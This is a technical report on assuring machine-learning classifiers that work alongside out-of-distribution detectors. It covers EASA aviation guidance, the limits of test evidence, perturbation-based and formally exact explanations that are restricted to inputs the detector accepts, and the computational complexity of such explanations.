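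In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (2025), Torens and Gupta of the German Aerospace Center report that the guidance requires developers to supervise environmental conditions during operation and check whether they match the training distribution. These two tasks correspond closely to ODD and OOD monitoring. Valentin and colleagues also find objectives for monitoring the model's output and its "situation representation". They use the network's embeddings as a stand-in for this representation, which is their own interpretation of the requirement.

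In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage data drift, declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. For explainability, it asks for the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand the system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, in detail that suits the situation. This requires much less than a full account of the network's computations. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. A developer who relies on the pilot to take over would therefore have to show that the pilot gets a clear alert and can realistically respond to it.

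EASA sets these objectives, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use. A developer could propose either paper's monitors but would have to justify the choice.

The guidance is not binding. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives and states that it does not guarantee approval. EASA may still refer to it when certifying a particular product, so developers have good reason to follow it. A third issue of the guidance, which EASA (2026) released as a draft in June, also covers advanced automation with little or no human involvement.

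EASA is preparing binding rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had not yet responded to the public comments in September 2026, and that a second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. The AI Act has limited direct application to civil aviation and relies on aviation legislation to include its requirements, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

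### What an assessor could infer

In tests by Dario and colleagues, the OOD monitor reacted strongly to noise and heavy defocus in synthetic images and hardly at all to medium frosted blur. An assessor could not treat acceptance by the monitors as evidence that an answer is right, since the network was wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three. The tests also do not show how often the monitors would fail with a real camera, because Dario and colleagues left out the dataset's real footage.

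Even a perfect result on the 2,212 images would prove little about rare failures. If the system had made no undetected errors and the images were independent samples from real flights, the assessor could be 95% confident that the rate of such errors was below about 0.14% per image. But the images show only 79 runways, and pictures of the same runway are very similar. Counting each runway once, and assuming that the 79 are typical, the assessor could conclude with the same confidence only that the system fails on fewer than about 3.7% of runways. For comparison, Valentin and colleagues give the safety target for large passenger aircraft as no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours.

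That target applies to failures of the aircraft, so other instruments and the crew can help to meet it. The assessor therefore needs to know how often three failures happen together: the network is wrong, the monitor accepts its answer, and nobody notices in time. Multiplying their separate rates would underestimate this if one cause, such as fog, makes all three more likely. Tests on single images cannot measure how often the failures coincide, but tests on complete approaches, with the crew and the other instruments included, could.

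## Explaining a prediction using only inputs the detector accepts

An assessor, or a doctor reading a diagnosis, may also want to know why the system gave a particular answer. Many explanation methods change the input and measure how the classifier responds. Occlusion, one of the simplest, slides a grey square over a picture and records how much the classifier's confidence falls at each position. If covering a giraffe's neck lowers the confidence in "giraffe" from 95% to 40%, the method marks the neck as important. LIME, another popular method, alters many parts of the input at random and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses.

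Some methods explain a prediction by covering part of the image and measuring how the classifier's confidence changes. Suppose confidence falls when a grey square covers a giraffe's neck. The cause may be that the neck is missing or that the square is unfamiliar, since the training data probably contained no giraffes with a grey square for a neck. These methods run the classifier on exactly the kind of input that a detector is supposed to reject.

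### How classifiers respond to altered inputs

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured how miscalibrated ImageNet classifiers are when parts of the image are replaced with zeros. On their scale, where 0 is perfect, the worst error was 0.418 for a ResNet-50 and 0.262 for a vision transformer. The usual correction, fitted on unaltered images, reduced the ResNet-50's worst error to 0.181 but raised the vision transformer's to 0.306.

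Their method, ReCalX, fits a separate correction for each level of alteration and brought both errors down to about 0.01. It also improved explanations. On an electricity dataset, removing the three features that the corrected explanations ranked highest and retraining the model raised its loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original explanations. But ReCalX changes only the confidence, so a classifier that gives an altered picture a strange label will still give that label after the correction.

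Another approach is to replace the missing parts with something realistic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends keeping altered inputs close to real data in this way, but notes that this requires an additional model, which also needs validation. Explanations based on altered inputs can also mislead when a system treats unnatural inputs differently from real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) propose defences against this problem in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*.

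### Socially misaligned explanations

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, ask why unfamiliar inputs should matter to an explanation. They argue that when someone replaces features and a given trained model's confidence drops, the replacement is clearly the cause. They are therefore unconvinced by an earlier objection that nobody can tell whether the drop comes from the lost information or from the shift in distribution.

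Their own objection is that explanations based on unfamiliar inputs can be "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. People expect a list of important words to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the model's response depends heavily on other things, such as its random starting weights and training settings.

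Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain its answer for "wonderful", an explanation method replaces the word with a mask symbol and measures the change in confidence. The mask never appeared in the training data for this task, so the data did not determine the model's answer for it. If the model is 98% confident that "wonderful" is positive and 90% confident that the mask is positive, the word gets an importance of 8 percentage points. Another training run might produce a model that is still 98% confident about "wonderful" but only 20% confident that the mask is positive, and the word would then get 78 points.

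This argument is strongest for a user who wants to know what the model learned. An engineer who wants to know how the system will react to a partly blocked camera has good reason to test it on blocked images, even if the reaction depends on the random starting point.

Hase and colleagues tested five ways of removing words, using two language models and ten random starting points for each condition. All five removed the same words, so differences in accuracy had to come from what was left in their place. On sentences from film reviews, replacing words with zeros lowered one model's accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing them with the mask. Filling the gaps with words to which a language model assigned high probability regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. A plausible new word may itself be evidence for a prediction, which would be a problem for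 realistic replacements in general.

Counterfactual Training adds a copy of every training example with most of its words removed and the label unchanged, so the model learns to predict the label from only part of a text. This improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by only 0.7 points on average.

It also changed how good the explanations appeared to be. The table gives two measures, in percentage points, for the best explanations that a random search found. "Confidence lost when kept" is the drop in the model's confidence when the input contains only the selected words, so lower is better. "Confidence lost when removed" is the drop when those words are missing, so higher is better. The SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage.

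| Dataset and training | Confidence lost when kept | Confidence lost when removed |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, standard | −1.5 | 87.4 |
| SNLI, counterfactual | 15.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ, standard | −0.6 | 55.8 |
| BoolQ, counterfactual | −2.5 | 31.6 |

Hase and colleagues think the standard models score better partly because it is easy to find some unfamiliar input that pushes a model's confidence to an extreme. The SNLI figures fit this account well. The BoolQ figures could also arise because a model trained to answer from a few words should lose less confidence when words are removed.

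The training is not guaranteed to remove the influence of the random starting point. It also produces a new model, so it cannot explain the answers of a model already in use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), a later paper on the same idea, found that ordinary models did worse on fully masked texts than a rule that always gives the most common label. Training on a mixture of masked and unmasked texts solved this without any loss of performance, though it took roughly twice as many passes through the data.

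### Weighting altered inputs by how normal they look

A detector can improve explanations without retraining the classifier. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) give each altered image a weight w between 0 and 1. A separate network measures how closely the image resembles any known class, on a scale where the original image gets 1 and a completely grey one gets 0. They chose weights over dropping images below a threshold because a threshold would treat all the remaining images alike and would be hard for users to choose.

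They added the weights to several methods, including RISE, which hides random parts of an image many times. If pⱼ is the classifier's confidence for the j-th altered image and Mⱼ records which pixels stayed visible, the weighted importance map is

importance = w₁p₁M₁ + w₂p₂M₂ + …

A pixel gets a high value if the classifier tends to be confident when that pixel is visible and the image still looks normal.

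One test deletes pixels in order of importance and averages the model's confidence as they are removed, so a lower number is better. For a ResNet-50, weighting improved the result slightly on ImageNet, from 0.116 to 0.113, but made it worse on the smaller VOC dataset, from 0.187 to 0.212. When Qiu and colleagues also multiplied the confidence in this test by w, weighting improved the VOC result from 0.120 to 0.083, but this is weaker evidence because the same weights shaped both the explanation and the test. In a study with 39 people, participants clearly preferred the weighted RISE maps to the original ones. However, they saw only images on which the two maps visibly differed, and they could judge only whether a map looked sensible, not whether it matched what the network computed.

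The weights can also mix the reasons for the label with the reasons the image looks normal. In the weighted version of occlusion, the importance of a covered patch is the original confidence minus w times the new confidence, where w is the covered image's weight. Suppose the classifier is 90% confident before and after a patch is covered, but the covered image has a weight of 0.5. The patch gets an importance of 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.45, although covering it didn't change the classifier's confidence.

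### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Formal methods identify which features are enough to guarantee a prediction, or which ones could change it, instead of measuring importance by degrees. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) defines both kinds of reason with and without a detector. Let x be the input to explain and S a set of its features.

- S is a **sufficient reason** if f(y) = f(x) for every input y that has the same values as x on all the features in S.
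- S is a **contrastive reason** if f(y) ≠ f(x) for some input y that has the same values as x on all the features outside S.

A sufficient reason explains why the classifier gave this label, and a contrastive reason explains how it could have given another. For either kind, researchers usually look for the smallest set of features, because small sets are easier to understand.

Both definitions cover every possible combination of feature values. Amir and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts images into the digits 0 and 1. A few pixels might guarantee the answer "0" for every image of either digit and still not be a sufficient reason, because the classifier might answer "1" if the remaining pixels showed part of a cat.

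The aligned versions count only inputs that the detector accepts:

- S is an **aligned sufficient reason** if f(y) = f(x) for every input y that matches x on S and has π(y) = 1.
- S is an **aligned contrastive reason** if f(y) ≠ f(x) for some input y that matches x outside S and has π(y) = 1.

The detector has to give a yes-or-no answer, so it needs the threshold that Qiu and colleagues avoided. Amir and colleagues also point out that π only approximates the inputs the user cares about. Finding aligned reasons can be much harder computationally than finding plain ones.

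### An example with three features

Suppose a hospital system receives three yes-or-no features. The first two, x₁ and x₂, record whether each of two thermometers shows a high temperature, and x₃ records whether the patient is over 40. The classifier reports a fever only if both thermometers read high:

f(x) = x₁ AND x₂

The detector accepts an input only if the thermometer readings x₁ and x₂ are equal, because the thermometers normally agree. The prediction to explain is for the patient (1, 1, 0). The table shows what happens when the thermometer readings change. Neither f nor the detector uses the patient's age, x₃, so changing it has no effect.

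| Input | Label from f | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | accepts |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | rejects |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | rejects |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | accepts |

Without the detector, x₁ = 1 is not sufficient for the label 1, because the input (1, 0, 0) gets the label 0. The same goes for x₂. The smallest sufficient reason is therefore {x₁, x₂}. Changing either thermometer reading changes the label, so {x₁} and {x₂} are each contrastive reasons.

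The detector rejects (1, 0, 0), so explanations no longer have to account for it. Every accepted input with x₁ = 1 also has x₂ = 1 and gets the label 1, so {x₁} is now sufficient by itself, as is {x₂}, whereas a sufficient reason needed two features without the detector. The smallest contrastive reason grows from one feature to two, {x₁, x₂}, because changing one reading alone now leads only to rejected inputs, and both have to change to reach (0, 0, 0).

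Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) proved in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that when only accepted inputs count, a set of features that guarantees the label can shrink or stay the same, while a contrastive reason can grow or stay the same. A set that guarantees the label for all inputs also guarantees it for the accepted ones, but some of its features may no longer be needed. Any accepted input that shows a set to be contrastive also does so without the detector, so restricting the inputs can never create a smaller contrastive reason.

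Yu and colleagues used rules extracted from the training data, such as "a husband is married", instead of a detector, and excluded any input that broke a rule. The table gives the average size of the smallest reasons for predictions made by boosted trees, which are classifiers that add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Dataset | Sufficient, all inputs | Sufficient, with rules | Contrastive, all inputs | Contrastive, with rules |
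|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lending (loans) | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |

The longer contrastive reasons can be more useful. In one example, a classifier predicts a low income for a separated man recorded as "not in family". Changing his marital status to "married" would change the prediction, but under an illustrative rule, every man recorded as "not in family" is separated. His family relationship must therefore change too for the input to be possible.

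### When a short reason is false

Suppose the second thermometer sometimes breaks, so that real patients arrive with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The explanation "the first thermometer read high" does not hold for these patients, because the classifier labels them 0 and the combined system rejects them.

The detector's false alarm rate only partly limits this problem. An aligned sufficient reason is true for every accepted input, so if the detector rejects at most 5% of normal inputs, the explanation is false for at most 5% of them. But that is a share of all normal inputs, and the explanation can be false for a larger share of the inputs it describes. Suppose 4% of patients have two high readings, 1% have a high reading only on the first thermometer, and the thermometers agree for everyone else. If the detector rejects only the patients whose thermometers disagree, its false alarm rate is 1%, but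 the explanation is false for one in five of the patients whose first thermometer reads high.

If the detector instead misses both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), meaning it wrongly accepts them, the smallest sufficient reason goes back to two features. That reason is longer than necessary but still true. Misses do more harm to contrastive reasons, because the accepted input that proves one may be impossible in practice.

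An extreme detector might accept only the patient's own input, (1, 1, 0). No accepted input then has a different label, so the empty set is a sufficient reason and there is no contrastive reason. The empty set is the shortest possible reason, but it contains no information about how the classifier works. A short aligned reason may therefore come from a simple classifier or from a very strict detector.

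An aligned reason may consist of a feature that counts against the prediction. Yu and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among three features, a, b and c, with the input (1, 1, 0). In every possible input where c is 0, both a and b are 1. So c = 0 is a sufficient reason for the answer 1, even though it counts as a vote for 0. This reason correctly predicts the classifier's answer on possible inputs, but it is a poor explanation of how the classifier reaches that answer.

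Some restrictions carry none of these risks because they hold by construction. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, studied a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries. The data record each patient's age group as seven yes-or-no features, exactly one of which is "yes". Without this restriction, a sufficient reason for one patient's prediction had four parts, two of which ruled out particular age groups. With the restriction, the patient's own age group replaced those two parts, leaving three. Since every real patient belongs to exactly one age group, none can be a counterexample to the shorter reason.

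A restriction learned from data is less certain. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) calls finding the right restrictions a major difficulty. Yu and colleagues' rules held for over 99% of test examples on average, and their method can list the rules that a particular explanation depends on. A user who knows of a married man living apart from his family can object to the rule about men recorded as "not in family". A neural network detector provides no such list for the user to check.

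### Three things to explain

A user of the combined system may want an explanation of the classifier's label, of that label given that the detector accepted the input, or of a rejection. In the table, y stands for any input that matches x on the features in S, and the last column uses the thermometer example.

| What the user wants explained | What S must guarantee | Smallest S |
|---|---|---|
| The label from f alone, for (1, 1, 0) | f(y) = f(x) | {x₁, x₂} |
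| The label given acceptance, for (1, 1, 0) | if π(y) = 1, then f(y) = f(x) | {x₁} or {x₂} |
| The rejection of (1, 0, 0) | π(y) = 0 | {x₁, x₂} |

An engineer debugging the classifier probably wants the first kind of explanation, since it includes the classifier's behaviour on inputs the detector would normally stop. A doctor who sees only accepted answers may prefer the second kind, provided it mentions the condition, as in "The first thermometer read high, and the detector accepted the input".

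An aligned reason cannot explain a rejected input. The values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 are an aligned sufficient reason for the label 0 only because no accepted input has both, which makes them an aligned sufficient reason for the label 1 too. Explaining the rejection requires examining the detector.

Readers can also confuse the label an input gets if accepted with the full output of the combined system, which can also be a rejection. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) treats a classifier with a reject option as a new classifier with "reject" as an extra output. Fernandes and Rocha do the same in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) for linear models that reject uncertain inputs. Under their definition, a sufficient reason for an accepted label must rule out both rejection and the other label.

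For the patient (0, 0, 0), fixing one low reading is enough to guarantee that f outputs 0, both in general and on accepted inputs. But if only x₁ = 0 is fixed, the second thermometer might read high, and the combined system would reject the input. Both readings must be fixed to guarantee that the system answers 0.

Gorji and Rubin distinguish between explaining "if the input is possible, it gets this label" and explaining "the input is possible and gets this label". They proved that the "and" version never gives shorter reasons and can give much longer ones. For the patient with the head injury, the "and" version had to list the values of all 25 yes-or-no features that encode age group, eye response and three other categories, mostly to establish that the record was valid.

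## How much harder a detector makes exact explanation

The thermometer example had three features, so checking all eight inputs was enough to find its smallest reasons. With fifty yes-or-no features, there are about 10¹⁵ possible inputs and as many sets of features that might be a reason. An exact explanation must hold for every input the detector accepts, so a practical method has to establish this without checking the inputs one by one.

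In 2020, Barceló and colleagues proposed measuring the interpretability of a type of model by how much computation its explanations require. By this measure, decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks if an algorithm can explain trees quickly but no algorithm can do the same for networks. The measure doesn't cover whether people find the explanations clear. Amir and colleagues applied it to classifiers paired with a detector and proved that explaining the pair can be as hard as explaining the detector alone, even when the classifier is very simple.

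### Four classes of problems

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, which here means the description of the two models and the prediction to explain. Four classes matter for these results:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.
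- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᴾ, contains problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible reply?", where checking one choice against one reply takes polynomial time.
- #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, in which the task is to find how many different pieces of evidence would pass the check.

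A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists and that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are even harder, but nobody has proved either.

### Three questions about a prediction

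Amir and colleagues studied three questions about a classifier f, a detector π and an input x:

- Smallest change: is there a contrastive reason with at most k features?
- Smallest sufficient reason: is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?
- Count: in how many ways can the features in a given set S change so that the detector accepts the result and f gives it a different label?

Asking either of the yes-or-no questions for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the size of the smallest reason.

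A single altered input is enough to verify a "yes" answer to the smallest-change question. Checking it only requires counting the altered features and running both models, so the problem is in NP. A single input cannot prove that a set of features is a sufficient reason, because every accepted input that matches x on the set must have the same label as x. Solving this problem means choosing a set and then checking all such inputs, so it is in Σ₂ᴾ. The counting problem is in #P. For the patient with two high temperature readings, for example, three ways of changing the readings alter the label, and the detector accepts one of them.

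These are upper limits on the difficulty. Some types of model are much easier to explain.

### Why the pair is as hard as the detector

Suppose someone has a fast method for explaining pairs and wants to use it to explain a single model g at an input x, where g is of the type used for detectors. They can build this pair:

f(y) = 1 if y = x, and 0 otherwise

π(y) = 1 if g(y) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise

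All three questions depend only on which inputs are both accepted by the detector and labelled differently from x by f. The detector accepts y exactly when g(y) ≠ g(x), and f gives every input other than x a different label from x. The inputs that meet both conditions are therefore exactly those that g labels differently from x, so the pair has the same reasons and counts as g alone. A fast method for pairs would also be a fast method for g.

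For example, suppose g outputs 1 if at least two of three switches are on, and x has all three on. The classifier then gives x one label and every other input another, and the detector accepts inputs with at most one switch on. Turning off one switch changes the classifier's label, but the detector rejects the resulting input. Turning off two changes the label and gives an input the detector accepts. The smallest change that meets both conditions is therefore two switches, which is also the smallest change that alters g's output.

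The proof needs a type of classifier that can recognise a single point. It also needs a type of detector that allows negation, because π is g when g(x) = 0 and the negation of g when g(x) = 1. The printed theorem of Amir and colleagues swaps these two conditions, but the text before it states them correctly. The condition on the classifier rules out trivial cases. If f gave every input the same label, no detector could make its explanations hard to find.

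In this construction the detector rejects x, though a user would normally ask about an answer the detector accepts. Making an exception to accept x changes no explanation, because an input counts against a reason only if its label differs from x's. A neural network can easily include this exception.

The pair is also at least as hard to explain as the classifier alone, provided the available detectors include one that accepts everything.

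### The cost of a neural-network detector

Amir and colleagues compared two simple types of classifier, decision diagrams and linear classifiers, each with and without a neural-network detector. In a decision diagram, each node tests one feature and sends the input along one of two branches, until it reaches a label. Branches can rejoin, unlike in a decision tree. The comparison used "free" diagrams, in which no path tests the same feature twice. A linear classifier outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the features is above a threshold.

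| Question | Decision diagram alone | With a neural detector | Linear classifier alone | With a neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Count | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a decision diagram alone, an algorithm can find the smallest change by working upwards from the labels. It gives each node the smallest number of changes that would take x from that node to a label other than f(x). A label different from f(x) gets 0, and one equal to f(x) gets infinity. Each node above them gets either the value of the branch that x follows or one plus the value of the other branch, whichever is smaller. No path tests a feature twice, so no change is counted twice, and the value at the top is the size of the smallest change.

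For a linear classifier, sorting the features is enough to find an exact explanation. Suppose the label is 1 when 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ is above 4.5, and all four features of x are 1, for a total of 11. Setting the features to 0 in order of weight, largest first, lowers the total to 6 and then to 3, so the smallest change that flips the label involves two features. The smallest sufficient reason is {x₁}, because its weight of 5 exceeds the threshold whatever the other features are.

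These shortcuts fail with a neural detector because a neural network can reproduce any logical formula. If the detector accepts exactly the inputs that make some formula true, and the classifier gives x one label and every other input another, then finding any contrastive reason means finding an input other than x that makes the formula true. This is essentially the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. So even without asking for the smallest change, it is hard to tell whether the detector accepts any input with a different label.

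Among the yes-or-no questions, adding a detector raises the complexity most for linear classifiers, where the smallest-sufficient-reason problem goes from P to Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Amir and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a classifier that tells the digits 0 and 1 apart. A small decision tree may be enough for that task, but a detector that excludes pictures of everything else may have to be a deep network.

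If the classifier is a neural network, as in most of the cases in this report, adding the detector does not change the complexity class of any of the three questions. Amir and colleagues proved this for every question of the same general form whose class lies in the polynomial hierarchy or is one of the corresponding counting classes. Exact explanation is already hard without the detector, though the computation may take much longer with two networks than with one.

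The theorems concern yes-or-no features, though Amir and colleagues state that some extend to other discrete values and that a group of pixels can count as one feature. Grouping the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image into 20 patches would leave only about a million possible reasons, but checking each one would still require covering every way of filling in the patches outside it.

### Merging the two models

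If the classifier and detector are of the same type, another approach is to merge them into one model of that type and explain the merged model g instead. Amir and colleagues define it as follows:

g = f OR (NOT π), if f(x) = 1

g = f AND π, if f(x) = 0

In both cases, g gives accepted inputs the same label as f does, and gives every rejected input the label of x. Rejected inputs are therefore never counterexamples to a reason, so the reasons for g's label at x are exactly the aligned reasons for the pair. The merged model g is only a tool for computing explanations. It cannot replace the combined system, because it never returns "reject" and each label needs its own version of g.

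Neural networks are easy to merge. Both run side by side on the same input, and extra layers combine their answers.

Decision trees can be merged too. For the AND version, an algorithm attaches a copy of the detector's tree to every leaf where f outputs 1, then deletes any test whose result is already determined by tests higher up the path. If the classifier has 50 leaves and the detector has 200, the merged tree has at most 10,000 leaves.

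Amir and colleagues apply the same construction to free decision diagrams, but it doesn't generally work for them. Several paths can lead to the same leaf, and the same test may come out "yes" on some and "no" on others. If the detector repeats that test, no single way of deleting the repeat is right for every path. Making a separate copy of the detector for each path would solve this, but there may be far too many paths. For example, a diagram that checks whether an odd number of 40 features are on needs only 79 tests, but about 550 billion paths lead to the answer "odd".

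Darwiche and Marquis (2011), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, show that no polynomial-time algorithm can combine any two free diagrams with AND unless P = NP. Their proof uses the fact that it is NP-complete to decide whether two diagrams that test the features in different orders accept a common input.

The same fact shows that a pair of free diagrams can be hard to explain. Let one diagram be the classifier and the other the detector, and let x be an input with the label 0. A contrastive reason exists exactly when both diagrams output 1 on some input. Finding the smallest change is therefore NP-complete for the pair, although it is easy for either diagram alone. Merging does work for diagrams that test the features in the same order. The error does not affect the table above, because the difficulty there comes from the neural network.

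### Two linear rules

Amir and colleagues proved that linear classifiers cannot be merged in this way unless P = NP. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any subset of some positive whole numbers adds up to exactly a given target T.

In a small example, each of the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 has a feature that switches it on or off. The classifier outputs 1 if the numbers switched on total at most T, and the detector accepts if they total at least T, so an accepted input with the label 1 must have a total of exactly T. At the input x, all four numbers are on and the total is 29, so if T is below 29, the detector accepts x and the classifier outputs 0. If T is 18, switching off 3 and 8 leaves 5 + 13, so the features for 3 and 8 form a contrastive reason. If T is 19, no subset has the right total, so there is no contrastive reason.

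An algorithm that found contrastive reasons for such pairs in polynomial time would therefore solve subset sum. If someone could merge the two rules into one linear classifier in polynomial time, the simple method for linear classifiers would be such an algorithm. (The printed proof gives the detector a constant of −T, which makes it accept only totals above T. A constant of ½ − T corrects this.)

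Subset sum is hard only when the numbers are very large. For small whole-number weights, an algorithm can go through the features one at a time and record the fewest changes needed to reach each combination of classifier total and detector total. With 50 features and weights between −100 and 100, each total has at most 5,001 possible values, so there are about 25 million combinations and 1.25 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can handle. Learned weights are rarely whole numbers, but a designer can scale and round them to get an explanation that is exact for the rounded model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) points out that counting for a single linear model also becomes feasible when the weights are small.

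### Pairs that stay easy

Some pairs of different types are easy to explain, such as a decision tree classifier with a linear detector. For each leaf with a different label, an algorithm can make the changes needed to reach that leaf. If the detector still rejects the result, the algorithm changes as few of the remaining features as possible to bring the detector's total above its threshold. This takes one sort per leaf. The same method works when the classifier is linear and the detector is a decision tree.

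When the classifier and detector are both decision trees, the algorithm can check every pair of a classifier leaf with a different label and an accepting detector leaf. It discards pairs that require a feature to have two values at once, and counts the changes that each remaining pair requires.

| Classifier | Detector | Finding the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Decision tree | polynomial time |
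| Decision tree | Linear | polynomial time |
| Linear | Decision tree | polynomial time |
| Linear | Linear | NP-complete |
| Free decision diagram | Free decision diagram | NP-complete |
| Any of these | Neural network | NP-complete |

A designer who needs exact explanations therefore has a good reason to choose a decision tree as the detector if one is accurate enough, though for images it probably won't be. A detector that takes a neural network's features as input doesn't count as simple here, even if its own formula is simple, because the pixels affect its output only through the network.

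The theorems take the detector as given, whether it is good or poor. If it is poor, an exact explanation based on it is exact about the wrong set of inputs. How hard it is to learn a good detector is a separate question.

### Many small models

Another way to simplify a model is to build it from many small parts. Bassan and colleagues studied ensembles, in which several models vote on the answer. Their results are relevant because combining a classifier with a detector also amounts to a vote. For example, f AND π is the majority vote of f, π and a third model that always answers 0.

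They found that all the questions they studied remain hard even if every tree or linear model in the ensemble has bounded size, as long as the number of models can grow. Reducing the number of models helps with decision trees but not with linear models.

| Question | A fixed number of decision trees | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | hard with two |
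| Smallest change | polynomial time | hard with two |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard with one | Σ₂ᴾ-complete with five |
| Count | polynomial time | hard with one |

If each of k trees has at most m leaves, the number of steps grows roughly like mᵏ, because the algorithm considers every combination of one leaf from each tree. A three-tree classifier and a two-tree detector, with 20 leaves per tree, would have 3.2 million combinations, which is manageable. A hundred such trees would have about 10¹³⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter, but detectors such as isolation forests usually use many shallow trees.

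When the number of trees is fixed, finding the smallest sufficient reason is still NP-hard, but an algorithm can find a minimal one in polynomial time. A sufficient reason is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it. A minimal reason isn't necessarily the smallest, since the same prediction might have one minimal reason with twelve features and another with four.

### Exact explanations from solvers

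A problem can be NP-complete and still have many instances that a computer solves quickly. Bassan and colleagues list several projects that explain tree ensembles by translating the question into logic or equations and passing it to a general-purpose solver. Yu and colleagues' reasons for boosted trees, described in the previous section, are exact answers to questions that are hard in the worst case.

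A solver can also find a minimal sufficient reason for a neural network. The procedure starts with all the features fixed and frees them one at a time. After each one, the solver looks for an input that matches x on the features still fixed but has a different label. If the solver finds one, the feature is fixed again; otherwise it stays free. This takes n searches for n features. The method works because fixing more features never makes a sufficient reason insufficient, even when only accepted inputs count.

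Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed a faster version called VeriX+. It uses Marabou, a solver for neural networks, and allows each free pixel to change only slightly, by 5% for handwritten digits and 1% for the other images they tested. VeriX+ improves on the basic method in three ways:

- It first computes how far a small change to each pixel could lower the network's score for the predicted class, and tries to free the least influential pixels first. This tends to give shorter explanations.
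- It tests whole batches of pixels together and splits a batch only if the test fails.
- It checks the most likely rival labels first, since those are the ones that a small change is most likely to produce.

If the solver cannot decide a case, VeriX+ keeps the pixels fixed. The explanation may then be longer than necessary, but it is still correct. The table compares average explanations from the earlier method, VeriX, with those from VeriX+ for convolutional networks.

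| Images | Pixels, VeriX | Pixels, VeriX+ | Seconds, VeriX | Seconds, VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 106 | 101 | 439 | 42 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 569 | 356 | 1,898 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10 | 665 | 554 | 1,617 | 371 |

Computing exact explanations for these networks is slow but possible. However, a reader probably learns very little from an explanation that lists more than half the pixels of a small photograph, even if it took only six minutes to compute.

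Limiting how far each pixel can change partly replaces a detector, because it excludes pictures that look very different from x. The rule is so simple that it adds almost no difficulty, but it also excludes most realistic alternatives, such as the same digit in another person's handwriting. To include realistic alternatives and still exclude strange images, a designer could merge the classifier with a neural detector, as described above, and give the merged network to the solver. The searches would probably take longer because the network would be larger.

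Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder, even with a solver. Each input the solver finds rules out some sets of features, and the algorithm has to propose a new set and search again. In the worst case, the number of searches grows exponentially.

### Looser definitions

A sufficient reason has to hold without exception, so a single unusual input can make it much longer. A looser definition requires only that the label stay the same with at least a set probability, such as 95%, when the other features vary at random. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) examined how such definitions affect the difficulty of explanation.

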